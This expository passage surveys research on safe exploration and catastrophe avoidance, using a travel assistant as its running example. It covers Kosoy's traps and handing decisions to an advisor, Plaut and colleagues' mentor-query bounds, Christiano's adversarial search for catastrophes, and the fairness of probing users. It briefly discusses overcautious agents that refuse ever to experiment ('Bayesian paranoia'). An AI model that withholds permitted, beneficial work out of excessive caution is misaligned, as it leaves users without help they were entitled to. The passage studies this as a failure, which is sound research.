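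The constraint protects the traveller less than its name suggests. It covers only the better of the two displayed options, so the other can be terrible in every round. This does no harm if the traveller always picks the better option, but under the Bradley–Terry model a traveller picks an option that is worse by 2 about 12 per cent of the time. The constraint is also cumulative, so rounds with the baseline can offset a bad pair. Because no score falls below zero, a pair of ruinous options takes no more rounds to offset than a pair of very poor ones, and 19 are always enough for either. Deb and colleagues leave for future work a stricter version in which each displayed pair must meet the baseline's standard on its own.

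### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Some harms are too large for any budget. Suppose the assistant misjudges a visa and the traveller is barred from a country for life. The menu will no longer include flights there, but regret doesn't measure the effect of a poor menu, so the assistant can have zero regret from the next day onwards.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state that causes lasting harm a *trap* and shows that no learner can avoid traps unaided. In one world, action A earns 1 every round and action B leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, so it must lose heavily in at least one of them. Never acting helps only if inaction is safe.

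Kosoy's solution lets the learner hand over a decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must take the best action with at least some small probability $\epsilon$ in every situation. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, one of which is true. From time to time it draws a hypothesis at random and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the learner hands over the decision. An action the advisor might take can't be a trap, so the learner can explore such actions freely and can end up doing better than the advisor.

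If $H$ is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the learner, regret is of order $H^{3/4}$ and the number of handovers is of order $H^{1/4}$. For $H=10{,}000$, these expressions equal 1,000 and 10, but they omit large multiplying factors. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the regret bound becomes informative only when $H$ exceeds about 46 million, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is one.

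Plaut and colleagues drop the list of hypotheses. In their model, each round has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. A risk of one in 10,000 per decision leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 decisions, so a low average risk isn't enough. They require the learner's total extra risk, compared with that of a mentor it can ask, to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

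Even with a perfectly safe mentor, this is impossible in general unless the learner keeps asking at a steady rate. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. With 1,000 sections, 10,000 decisions and 100 questions, the learner has to guess about 9,000 times and gets half of those guesses wrong. If each wrong guess adds a one in 4,000 risk of catastrophe, on average, the learner has about a one in three chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

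Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed under two further assumptions:

- The mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.
- *Local generalisation* holds, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

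The learner then follows an ordinary prediction method most of the time and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks before taking any action if the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The prediction method keeps mistakes rare, and the distance rule keeps each of them small.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward where traps exist. They compare the learner and the mentor along separate paths from the same start, so a learner that enters a trap in round one adds to its loss in every round it spends there. One wrong turn can therefore lose up to $T$. But if the total chance of a wrong turn goes to zero, the expected loss grows more slowly than $T$, and they prove this slower growth.

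The difficulty is the number of questions. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the earlier paper's bound is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ and the later one's is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For 10,000 decisions, omitting constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,150 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3,980 | 2,150 |
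| 10 | 8,030 | 6,580 |

With ten numbers, the traveller would have to answer a question before about two-thirds of all bookings. Halving that share would take four million times as many decisions. The learner also needs a reliable way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, which the later paper calls a major open problem. The paper suggests that starting with a record of past decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions, and a travel assistant with years of the traveller's bookings would have such a record.

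Asking during the trip may be too late. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, assumes that a judge can examine imagined episodes before the system acts but can't be consulted while it is acting. The developer searches for situations in which the system would cause a catastrophe, adds them to the training data with a penalty, and repeats this until the search finds none. The search is exponentially large, so Christiano proposes training a second system to look for failures. That works only if the second system is at least as good at finding failures as the real world is at producing them. The judge must also recognise a catastrophe, and a powerful system's worst actions may look inoffensive to a human. A commenter adds that if the judge looks only at outcomes, some worlds will produce a catastrophe whatever the system does.

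*Online Learning 2* describes a bandit version, by Jessica Taylor, in which the learner may pick catastrophic options during a simulated or supervised trial. If catastrophes are rare, ordinary sampling takes a huge number of trials to find them. The proposed method instead samples from a guess at which situations are dangerous, so the number of trials depends on how good the guess is rather than on how rare catastrophes are. For the travel assistant, a designer could fill the trial with funerals, visa deadlines and last trains home. According to the post, the guess may be hard to make, and the method fails if the system can affect the world outside its simulation.

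### Who bears the probes

A probe that does no lasting harm is still an experiment on a person. In a 2016 paper on automated experimentation, Sarah Bird and colleagues raised the problems of consent, unequal burdens and lost trust.

Consent is fairly easy to arrange, because an optimistic assistant can check whether it would have made the same booking without the uncertainty bonus. If not, the booking is a probe, and the assistant can tell the traveller so and offer the booking it would have made without the bonus. General permission given on the first day is weaker, because no one can know yet which options the assistant will test.

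When many users share one set of weights, the burden of probing is hard to spread evenly, because early users get most of the probes and later users benefit from the results. The uncertainty bonus is also largest for features that few people's trips involve, so a wheelchair user may be sent to unfamiliar stations more than their fair share. The same probe can also hurt some people more than others. If a probe makes them miss a train, an office worker may only have to apologize, while a shift worker may lose a day's pay. An assistant that counts both as the same loss will not account for this.

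Deb and colleagues observe that a user who keeps seeing two unappealing options has little reason to keep trusting the system. Losing that trust can do more harm than the probe itself. Suppose an assistant would improve each of the traveller's next 5,000 decisions by 0.1, for a total gain of 500. If one bad booking raises the chance that the traveller stops using the assistant by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is 5, in addition to the loss of about 1 from the booking itself.

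Refusing to probe also harms people. In Deb and colleagues' linear simulation, only 14 per cent of options were better than the baseline, yet always using the baseline produced 3.5 times the regret of cautious learning. If the assistant never experiments, the wheelchair user may spend years on a slow route because nobody has checked whether the faster station has a working lift. These losses are easy to overlook because no single morning goes badly enough for anyone to complain. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy treats both falling into traps and "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent is too afraid of traps to try anything, as failures to avoid.

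This is a strong argument for probes that the traveller can recover from. It is much weaker for the others, because an assistant that has been too cautious can start probing later, but it can't undo a missed funeral. The assistant also doesn't always have to cause a harm to learn about it. It can find out how much the traveller would mind missing a funeral without making them miss one, and it can check the station's lift with one phone call.
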